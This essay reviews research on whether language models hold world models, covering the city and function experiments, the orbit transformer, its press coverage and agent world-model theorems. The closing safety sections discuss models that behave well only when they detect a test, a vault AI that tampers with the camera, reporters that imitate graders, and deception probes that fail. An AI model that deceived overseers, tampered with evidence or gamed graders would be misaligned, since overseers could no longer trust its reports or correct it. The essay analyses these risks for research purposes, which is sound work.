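The cities experiment by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, is probably the closest counterpart in language to the adaptation test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, identifying each city only by a code such as "City 50337". Each city had 5,045 statements, nearly all giving its distance or compass direction from one of 500 known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred.

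They then asked the models about the cities without showing them any of the distances. Across ten fine-tuned models, 56 percent of answers named the right city. Asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with the four wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent. No single statement in the training data contained this information, and the models had to answer without reasoning in writing. GPT-4 did much better after the same kind of training. With in-context learning, where up to 200 of the statements were put in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline.

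The set-up gave the models some help. In both training and testing, the instructions said that each code stood for a real city and that the models had access to the real names. The cities were also famous, because less prominent ones had not worked. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to other places in Turkey.

Better data would not have solved this problem. Even with errors as large as those Treutlein and colleagues added, 500 distances in different directions can fix a position to within about 20 kilometres, and Ankara is about 350 kilometres from Istanbul. The models could tell Paris from London, which are about the same distance apart. They seem to have chosen among well-known cities instead of working out a point on a map.

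The models also extrapolated badly. For cities outside the training data that were more than 2,000 kilometres away, their typical error was 283 kilometres. They did worse on closer cities, and on the distance between a coded city and its real counterpart, which is zero. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those they were trained on. A model could identify City 50337 as Paris and still get its distance from Paris wrong, so the extrapolation test alone might have suggested that the models had not learned where the city was.

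### Functions known only from examples

Another of their experiments resembles the search for a force law. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the output of short Python programs that used functions with meaningless names. In one program, which printed kwoats(−75), the correct output was −19. There were 19 functions, such as x − 11 and 3x + 2, and 96,000 training programs with inputs from −99 to 98. The model saw each function with each input about 13 times, so it could have done well in training by memorising a table of about 3,800 entries. Treutlein and colleagues then asked it to write a definition of each function.

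The models wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, even though a table contains no definitions. They could also find an input that would produce a given output, although they had previously only predicted outputs from inputs.

The results varied by function. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign that they could define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why. Unfamiliarity with a function can't fully explain the failures, because the models did well on x + 883 in a separate run.

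The models did worst at combining functions, the test closest to using one law across tasks. They were trained on combinations of eight functions and tested on combinations of others that they had learned only separately. They beat the baseline by 6 percent when they had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20 percent when they had to add or subtract the outputs. So the orbit transformer's failure to use what it had learned on a new task is not limited to networks trained on coordinates.

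### An existing entry or a new map?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such fine-tuning changes, using the same two tasks and Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights. They trained a small add-on to one layer and found that it shifted the activations in almost the same direction whatever the text. They then left the model's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to the activations wherever the code name occurred. This worked at least as well as the add-on.

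They suggest that the model already represents cities such as Tokyo, and that training finds a vector that makes the code name lead to the existing representation. On this account, the model matches the distances to the city it already knows that fits them best, and learns no geography from them. This would also explain why Ankara became Istanbul.

However, the code name does not simply become a copy of the city's name. A vector that made it one should resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code that stands for London, but the trained vector pointed in a very different direction. Retraining from a different random start produced yet another vector. The results also depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. When Wang and colleagues trained add-ons to all layers at once, the model could no longer identify the hidden cities and functions.

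*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) considers similar explanations for how models recognise a fictional chatbot from its behaviour. The model might infer a description of the behaviour and then recall which chatbot fits it. Alternatively, training might have moved the chatbot's name and description close together, so that activating one activates the other.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the city experiment is poor evidence that models can infer a new structure from scattered data, but it is still evidence about how their existing knowledge is organised. A vector that fits the distances from Paris also gives the model the city's country and food, which need not happen if the model stored the distances separately from everything else about the city. This suggests a shared representation, although it may just be the representation of the name "Paris", through which a model can retrieve every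 fact about the city.

Later experiments found much broader effects of fine-tuning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A model that used old names only for birds would have fitted the training data equally well, so the result reveals an inductive bias. Researchers could see this bias without first defining a state.

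### Running the inductive bias probe on a language model

Vafa and colleagues regard this line of work as close to their own method, and propose using their inductive bias probe to test whether such knowledge amounts to a robust world model. But the probe needs 100 fine-tuned copies of the model, each tested on about 2,000 inputs, while the city experiment used ten copies of GPT-3.5 and five of GPT-4.

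Even that was barely practical with commercial models. Treutlein and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the function experiment because of the cost, and used a different version of GPT-3.5 for one task to avoid OpenAI's limits on fine-tuning.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI ran the fine-tuning and did not disclose exactly how. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on flips of a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, and the models learned a probability above 0.9 instead of 0.8. This might have come from the models' earlier training or from something in OpenAI's procedure, but outsiders couldn't tell which. If an undisclosed procedure also affects how a model extrapolates, researchers can't attribute the probe's result to the model.

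Vafa and colleagues' definition also lets researchers put each dataset in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. But prompting may test something different from fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 could identify the cities after fine-tuning but not from a prompt. A current model that reasons in writing might work out the state step by step, even if it had not represented that state before.

Open models remove most of these obstacles. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 have public weights, and Wang and colleagues have published their code and data. The probe also needs little computation. If each text has 100 tokens and training makes ten passes through each dataset, the whole probe takes about 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 12 billion weights. A single data-centre GPU can do that in an hour or two.

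The remaining obstacle is that there is no agreed state to test for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a state that someone has specified. However, the discrete-state version of the probe requires only knowing whether two texts end in the same state, not a full description of each state. Researchers can make sure they know this by generating the texts themselves.

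Suppose Ann is in the hall with a key and an empty box. In one story she puts the key in the box, carries the box to the kitchen and takes the key out. In another she puts the key in the box, takes it out and carries the box to the kitchen. The two stories can use the same sentences in a different order, but the key ends up in the kitchen in the first and in the hall in the second. A model therefore can't tell the outcomes apart by checking which words occur. Averaged static embeddings would fail because they ignore word order, so they would make a useful baseline.

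The researcher could then give each final state a random label and run the probe as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello boards. Short computer programs would bring the test closer to physics, because the values of a program's variables form an exact state and the programming language determines how each line changes it.

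## Do failures on simple physics count against language models?

Vafa and colleagues did not run the full inductive bias probe on any language model, so their main result bears on language models only by analogy. Written out in full, the argument from the orbit transformer to language models runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer trained on orbits forecast them almost perfectly.
2. After fine-tuning on new tasks, it did not extrapolate by Newton's law.
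3. Developers train language models with the same kind of objective, predicting the next token, on much messier data.
4. Therefore, a language model's accurate predictions are no evidence that it has a world model.

Some readers go a step further and conclude that language models have no world models at all.

### What follows and what doesn't

The orbit transformer is a counterexample to the claim that accurate prediction guarantees a world model, at least if a world model has to include the law governing the orbits. So Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality can't be true of every kind of data.

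The orbit result may weaken good prediction as evidence of a world model, but it does not follow that good prediction is no evidence. That would require networks without a world model to predict just as well as networks with one. To use invented figures, suppose that half of all networks have a world model, and that 90 percent of those predict well, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Out of 100 networks, 45 predict well with a world model and 15 without one, so good prediction raises the chance of a world model from 50 to 75 percent. If the orbit result persuades us that 60 percent of networks without a world model predict well, good prediction still raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent.

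That may be nearly true for a lone planet, because an ellipse describes its path exactly. The main question is whether text has an equally good substitute for a world model. Nobody knows of a compact one, but a language model can hold an enormous number of local rules.

The conclusion that language models have no world models has weaker support. By the same reasoning, one could argue that language models must represent the world because Othello-GPT, which learned to predict the next token, represents the board. Anyone who finds that argument too quick should think the same of the argument from planets.

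### How people used the result

Vafa summarised the paper in July 2025 by writing that foundation models "can have great predictions with poor world models". The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it generally does. His co-author Peter Chang told MIT that there had been a lot of hype about foundation models for single fields such as biology, physics and robotics, which people train to make predictions in the hope that they will acquire knowledge of the field. The orbit transformer is much more like those models than like ChatGPT, so the result applies more directly to them.

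But MIT asks in its headline whether "large language models" can figure out the real world, and the article describes no experiment on one. A year earlier, MIT had similarly overgeneralized in the headline *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, about work by the same group that mostly tested small transformers trained on taxi routes and Othello.

The term "foundation model" caused some of the confusion. It usually means a very large network trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, but Vafa and colleagues use it for any learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function. Van Allen, in *Lack of world modeling means LLMs will not get to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), takes it to mean a language model and concludes that language models "don't create world models from the data they are trained on". Big Think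 (2025) takes it to mean an underlying law of nature that the network was supposed to find.

Big Think's column warns readers against "vibe physics", in which people believe they are making discoveries by chatting with a language model. It reports that every language model failed "spectacularly" to infer gravity from the orbits of an enormous number of planets. In fact, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given five orbits, one per prompt, and had to fill in missing numbers. The column's advice to check a theory by calculation is sound regardless of what these models can do.

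Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)* contrasts a scientific model, built on a few fundamental principles, with an arbitrary set of predictions that "happened to match the data". The second description understates the transformer's success, because its forecasts were also accurate for solar systems it had never seen. The commentary also says the language models showed "the same incoherence" as the transformer, which gave a different law for each sample. Vafa and colleagues list only one fitted law per language model, so their results can't show whether a model's law varied between samples.

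The Algorithmic Bridge takes the changing laws as a sign that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to learn a world model. One network's failure doesn't show this, and the formula search may have produced the different laws by chance. The article concludes more mildly that language models, "at least as they are now, are insufficient" for automating scientific discovery.

Relying mainly on chess, Marcus reached the more sweeping conclusion that language models have no world models. His essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, which predates the orbit paper, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. Marcus returned to chess in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is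 Finally Breaking* (2025), two months after the orbit paper appeared, and did not mention planets.

Marcus's chess examples involve actual language models, so they don't rely on an analogy with another kind of network. They are good evidence that ChatGPT's grasp of the board was unreliable in 2025, but weaker evidence that it had no representation of the board, because even the Othello network trained on random games occasionally picked an illegal move. Marcus accepts the Othello work as a solid result, but he also wants a model that one can point to and update, like a database. Few neural networks would meet that standard, regardless of how they handled planetary motion.

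### Size

The Algorithmic Bridge objects that the orbit transformer, with 109 million weights, is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. Perhaps a network with a trillion weights would succeed where this one failed.

The transformer probably did not fail because it had too few weights. Newton's law takes only a few multiplications and a division, and the network was large enough to make almost perfect forecasts. It also had enough training. Vafa and colleagues ran through the 20 billion tokens 25 times, and a single pass provides about 180 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 290 for the smallest Llama-2. Liu and colleagues got transformers to represent the force by changing the inputs and the context, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle.

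A larger network also has room for more local rules, so size could make it less likely to learn a unified law. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Probes recovered places and dates more accurately from the largest Llama-2 model than from the smallest, but enlarging a video network did not help it with balls moving at unfamiliar speeds. Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit transformer at only one size, so we can't tell from their result whether a network with a trillion weights would do better or worse.

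### Variety of data and tasks

The orbit transformer only had to continue ellipses, so nothing in training rewarded it for finding the law behind them. Language models train on text that covers tides, pendulums, cannonballs and rockets as well as orbits. As Vafa points out, the same laws explain all of these, so a network that had learned them could use them instead of a separate rule for each. This difference favours language models, because their training creates an incentive to find common principles.

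How much a network benefits from learning exact physics depends on the text it is trained to predict. An article about a pendulum seldom contains enough measurements for an exact calculation to improve the network's predictions. The network can usually predict the next word if it has learned that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, even if it hasn't learned that the period grows with the square root of the length.

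The best evidence that variety matters comes from comparing models trained on different data from the same domain. Transformers trained on random taxi routes or random Othello games handled detours far better than those trained on shortest routes or championship games. But each of those models learned only one task. A direct test would train one transformer on orbits, pendulums and projectiles together, then fine-tune it to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues did with a transformer trained only on orbits.

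### Text that states the laws

The training data of language models are messier than orbits, as the argument says, but they also include the law of gravity. A language model might therefore have a good model of gravity even if it couldn't discover the law from trajectories, as is true of most physics students.

The same fact makes a failure to apply the law count more against a model. Vafa and colleagues tested the three commercial models in what they call a small-scale experiment. They addressed each model as a physics expert and told it that a planet was orbiting the sun. Despite this strong hint, most of the predictions were poor.

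Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested language models on pulleys, using methods that psychologists developed to study people's mental models. In one task, models estimated a system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies a pull. In an ideal system with one rope, this equals the number of stretches of rope that hold up the load, so four stretches let a person lift 100 kilograms with the force needed for 25. A model could estimate this by counting the pulleys in the drawing, but the count misleads if one of them carries no load. Robertson and Wolff therefore tested whether models could tell relevant parts from irrelevant ones. Their subtitle refers to "brittle world model use", which implies that the models have world models to use, a more moderate verdict than Marcus's.

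### Training after pretraining

The premise that language models have the same training objective is true only of pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to produce likely text. Developers then train them to follow instructions, and reward many of them for reaching correct answers to problems after reasoning in writing. These rewards could strengthen a model's use of physical laws, or teach it better shortcuts for the kinds of problem it practises on.

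Written reasoning also lets a language model work in steps. The orbit transformer had to produce each force in one pass through its layers, while a language model can write down a distance, square it, try a formula on the known points and drop it if it doesn't fit. This is closer to how Kepler worked. Panchekha, who set out to give an AI simulated data like Kepler's without mentioning orbits, notes that Kepler's calculations filled hundreds of pages. One difficulty was that the observations showed Mars from a moving Earth, whose orbit Kepler also had to work out.

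This difference clearly favours language models, but in 2025 it was not enough. All three commercial models were reasoning models, and the prompt told them they could reason as much as they liked. Marcus also cites the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got o3 to make illegal chess moves after only four and six moves. The best opposing evidence, such as GPT-5.2's work on gluons, is more recent. Because such a model can keep part of its working in the text, its success is weaker evidence about the state its activations represent.

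### Prediction, state and law

The orbit result can also help clarify what people mean when they say a language model has a world model. They could mean that it predicts accurately, that it has a state it can use, or that it derives its predictions from one law, and a model can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three. Sendhil Mullainathan, the paper's senior author, told MIT that researchers know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well but need a way to test "whether it has understood well".

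| System | Accurate prediction | Usable state | One law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed tide table | Yes | No | No |
| Orbit transformer | Yes | Perhaps for forecasting, but not on the new tasks | No sign of Newton's |
| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes | Yes, for choosing moves | None found |
| Simulator based on Newton's law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, the failures show that researchers need to test for a physical law directly before claiming that a model has learned it. Accurate forecasts, or a probe that finds positions, are not enough. The failures don't count against world models in general.

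The underlying disagreement is older than language models. The Algorithmic Bridge recalls a 2011 symposium at which the linguist Noam Chomsky imagined analysing huge numbers of videotapes of leaves blowing outside his window. He granted that this would predict what happens next better than any physicist could, but denied that it was science. Peter Norvig, then at Google, replied that some phenomena, including language, are random enough that a statistical model is the right kind of account. Chomsky could be right about gravity and Norvig about much of language. The lack of a short law would then be a fault in an orbit model, but not in every part of a language model.

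### People who predict without the law

Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses using the fact that eclipses recur after about 18 years. They would have failed as badly as the transformer if asked for the force between the Earth and the Moon, but nobody would conclude that they had no model of the world, or even of the sky. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the everyday example of a cup of juice being knocked over. Anyone who sees it happen knows that the juice will end up on the floor, without any equation for how liquids flow.

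Vafa has remarked that people move from good predictions to world models all the time. That is true of humanity as a whole, but getting from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's *Principia* took nearly eighty years, and very few people contributed. Almost everyone would fail a test that required discovering the law of gravitation unaided. Most people who know the law learned it from a teacher or a book, much as language models learned it from text.

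But the transformer's failure with the force arrows for our solar system is worse than not knowing Newton's law of gravity. Kepler did not know the inverse-square law either, but he would have noticed from a few examples that the arrows all pointed at the Sun.

Vafa and colleagues report no human results for the prompt they gave the language models. A physicist given that prompt would probably plot the unexplained numbers against distance and soon find the law. Someone who had never studied physics might draw a smooth curve through the known values over time. That curve could be quite accurate between the known points, yet a formula fitted to it might look nothing like Newton's. The language models are harder to excuse than someone with no physics training, because they can state the law when asked.

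## Why does it matter for AI safety whether language models hold coherent world models?

Developers judge whether a language model is safe to release largely by how it behaves in tests. If a model relies on disconnected shortcuts, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If it has a coherent model of the world, its abilities should carry over to new conditions, but they may include unwanted ones, such as working out that it is being tested.

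### What follows from each answer

The taxi network did well until researchers forced it to take detours, which shows the danger of a model relying on shortcuts. Suppose a language model handles a subject with thousands of separate rules, and one faulty rule applies to one request in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time, yet it would come up about 100 times in a million uses. If the model applied one general rule everywhere, a fault in that rule would probably show up in many of the tests. Li and colleagues list safety and reliability among the issues at stake, and write that the crucial question is often whether good performance has any chance of extending beyond the test conditions.

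A coherent world model would make a system's competence easier to predict, but not its goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. This can happen whenever two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. In new conditions, a system that relies on shortcuts will often do something useless, while one with a good model of its surroundings could competently pursue the wrong goal.

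Such a system could also plan further ahead and reconstruct facts that its developers left out of the training data, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. Its world model could include its own situation, such as whether it is being tested. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests may show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Detecting a test might not take much of a world model, though, since test questions may have a recognisable style.

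Better world models can also make systems safer. *From Word to World* (2025) describes language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments, and reports that agents made safer decisions using these predictions. The benefits depended on how well the training data covered the behaviour the models had to predict.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, highly capable agents must have a world model. The worries about coherent models would matter less if such agents could do without one.

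They assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of those probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is more than Li and colleagues require, because it covers what happens next as well as the current state.

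The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so a δ of 0 means a perfect agent.

Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30 percent of the time, and the door shuts again after each push. The robot begins by turning left to bet that it will open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or right to bet that it will open the door more than k times. For k = 2, the chances of success are 38 percent on the left and 62 percent on the right, so a competent robot turns right. For k = 3, they are 65 and 35 percent, so it turns left. An observer who knows nothing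 about the door can estimate the probability as 0.3 because the robot switches at three out of ten. With a δ of 0.5, the robot might switch at any k from 2 to 4, so the estimate would be rougher.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps and 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. The result holds however the developers built or trained the agent, but not for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can always make the best choice without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

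They also tested the method on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. He also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that never act at random. For example, the robot might choose between opening the door on a single push and failing to open it a given number of times in a row. If a push has a 30 percent chance of opening the door, failing three times in a row has a 34 percent chance, so the robot prefers to fail. Failing four times in a row has only a 24 percent chance, so the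 robot prefers to open the door. From these two choices alone, an observer could place the probability that a push opens the door between 0.28 and 0.32.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right that the agent must contain the information in a world model, since its choices can't reveal probabilities that nothing in it reflects. But the theorem doesn't require that information to take a form as compact as a law, so it doesn't settle the dispute about shortcuts. In the experiment, the entire world model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, which an agent could store in a table or spread over many local rules. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

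Real language models don't fit the assumptions well either. If the state is the whole text so far, a conversation can never return to an earlier state. More importantly, a language model receives only text, which leaves out most of the world behind it.

Cifuentes proves a version of the theorem for partly hidden worlds, but he calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. An agent can achieve the goals in his proof by moving at random after the first step, and it may succeed without noticing. The result also depends on defining the goals by the true, hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. People mostly judge language models by their visible output, so this exception may fit practice better than the theorem does.

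It is also hard to check whether a given model is competent enough for the theorem to apply. Its success rate has to be close to the best possible one, and nobody can calculate the best possible rate for a real task without already knowing how the world works. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

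### Asking a system what it knows

To use a system's information about the world for oversight, the overseer has to translate it into human terms, and the translation has to stay correct in cases that no human can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this as a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a computer-controlled vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. That plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The paper aims to prevent this by training a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

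People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, which is when people need a reporter.

One remedy Christiano and colleagues consider is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, so that the labels come from someone who knows the trick. But a reporter could get these cases right by simulating an unusually careful human observer. Another is to give people AI assistants so that they can understand harder tricks, but the system might still exploit some fact about transistors that neither they nor their assistants had discovered.

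The hardest case is ontology mismatch, where the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human ones. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, translation is easy, because a program can search the points for the diamond. But the best predictor might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Similarly, a network that forecasts orbits only by fitting ellipses might have no representation of force for a reporter to translate.

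The proposal also assumes that the predictor internally represents the tampering. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must, because otherwise it couldn't forecast what the camera will show. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. The orbit transformer casts doubt on this same step from good prediction to a world model. A predictor might forecast a picture of a diamond just because the camera nearly always shows one. The argument is more convincing when the picture depends on exactly how the tampering is done.

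Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about which of the two reporters training produces. If the grader that rewards answers during training sometimes makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the maximum reward will imitate the grader instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator.

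The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes a training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well. Real networks have inductive biases, so training may favour direct translation if that is the easier function to learn. The theorem shows only that perfect grading can't guarantee this. It also covers only methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest also using the system's internal states to provide feedback.

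### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers can fit a linear probe to a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones, or honest responses from deceptive ones. They usually score the probe by its AUROC, which for a deception probe is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen deceptive response as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

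Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes fitted on simple data can work well but raise false alarms on honest responses. A single probe meant to catch every kind of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each kind would have raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. The wording of the instructions behind the training examples explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, so a probe's success depends heavily on a choice that has little to do with the model.

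In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) attributes failures of this kind to narrow training data. He tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. When he added training examples in varied styles, the average AUROC on unseen styles reached about 0.98 in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. This is encouraging, although a new style is a much smaller change than a new reason to deceive.

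*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a problem that variety of style can't fix. If researchers fit a truth probe only on cases in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the probe may have learned to detect either. The two differ only when the model has to deceive. If the instructions are to say that Paris is in Italy, for example, the true answer is "France" and the prescribed answer is "Italy". On such cases, the probe's AUROCs for the true answer and the prescribed answer must add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.37 at detecting the true answer scores 0.63 at detecting the prescribed one.

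This may explain why probes did worse than guessing in two 2026 studies that the paper cites. Their AUROC was 0.374 when prompts told models to deceive, and averaged 0.376 after further training with rewards. These scores don't necessarily mean that the models had lost track of the truth. A probe can also succeed on honest answers without detecting truth. In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on new examples of honest answers, but on the same set of conflicting cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

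The two readings of the probe resemble the direct translator and the human simulator, which also agree on all the training data. A partial remedy for probes is to include training cases where the true answer and the prescribed one differ, but researchers must know the truth in those cases. They know which country Paris is in, but if a plan to protect a diamond is too complex for them to follow, they don't know whether the vault's camera shows the real diamond afterward.

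### Starting from an explicit model

Some safety researchers would rather build a world model that people can inspect than search for one inside a network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining an explicit mathematical model of the world, a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's behaviour would lead only to those outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own. Richens and colleagues describe such passive systems as "essentially world models".

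The simulator of a planet and its star is the ideal case of an explicit model, but nobody has one for most of the world. Richens and colleagues think it's reasonable to expect the abilities of trained systems to outpace our ability to build accurate models of complex environments. They point out that AI systems already solve some prediction problems in fields that people can't yet model.

A proof is also only as reliable as the model it assumes. In the simulated solar systems used to train the orbit transformer, the planets don't pull on one another, so one could prove that two planets whose ellipses never meet will never collide. The proof would be logically valid, but it wouldn't hold for real planets, which gradually change one another's orbits.

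If developers train the world model instead of writing it, they face the problem of translation again. They can't check a rule such as "the diamond must stay in the room" until they find how the model represents the diamond. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to a Scientist AI, so having no goals would not solve the problem. If its training rewards answers that graders believe, it too may learn to imitate the graders. Christiano and colleagues see a practical problem with simply avoiding systems that choose plans people can't follow, because someone will have a strong incentive to build such systems if they turn out to be very effective.

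Richens and colleagues hope to recover the explicit model from the capable agent's choices. The model would then become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the procedure requires goals that refer to particular states, so the overseer and the agent must already share the concepts for describing those states. The procedure is also least reliable for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the bound for an agent with a δ of 0.1 and goals of 1,001 steps allows an error of 0.0015, larger than the probability itself. The recovered model could put the chance of disaster at zero, and a verifier using that model would approve the action.
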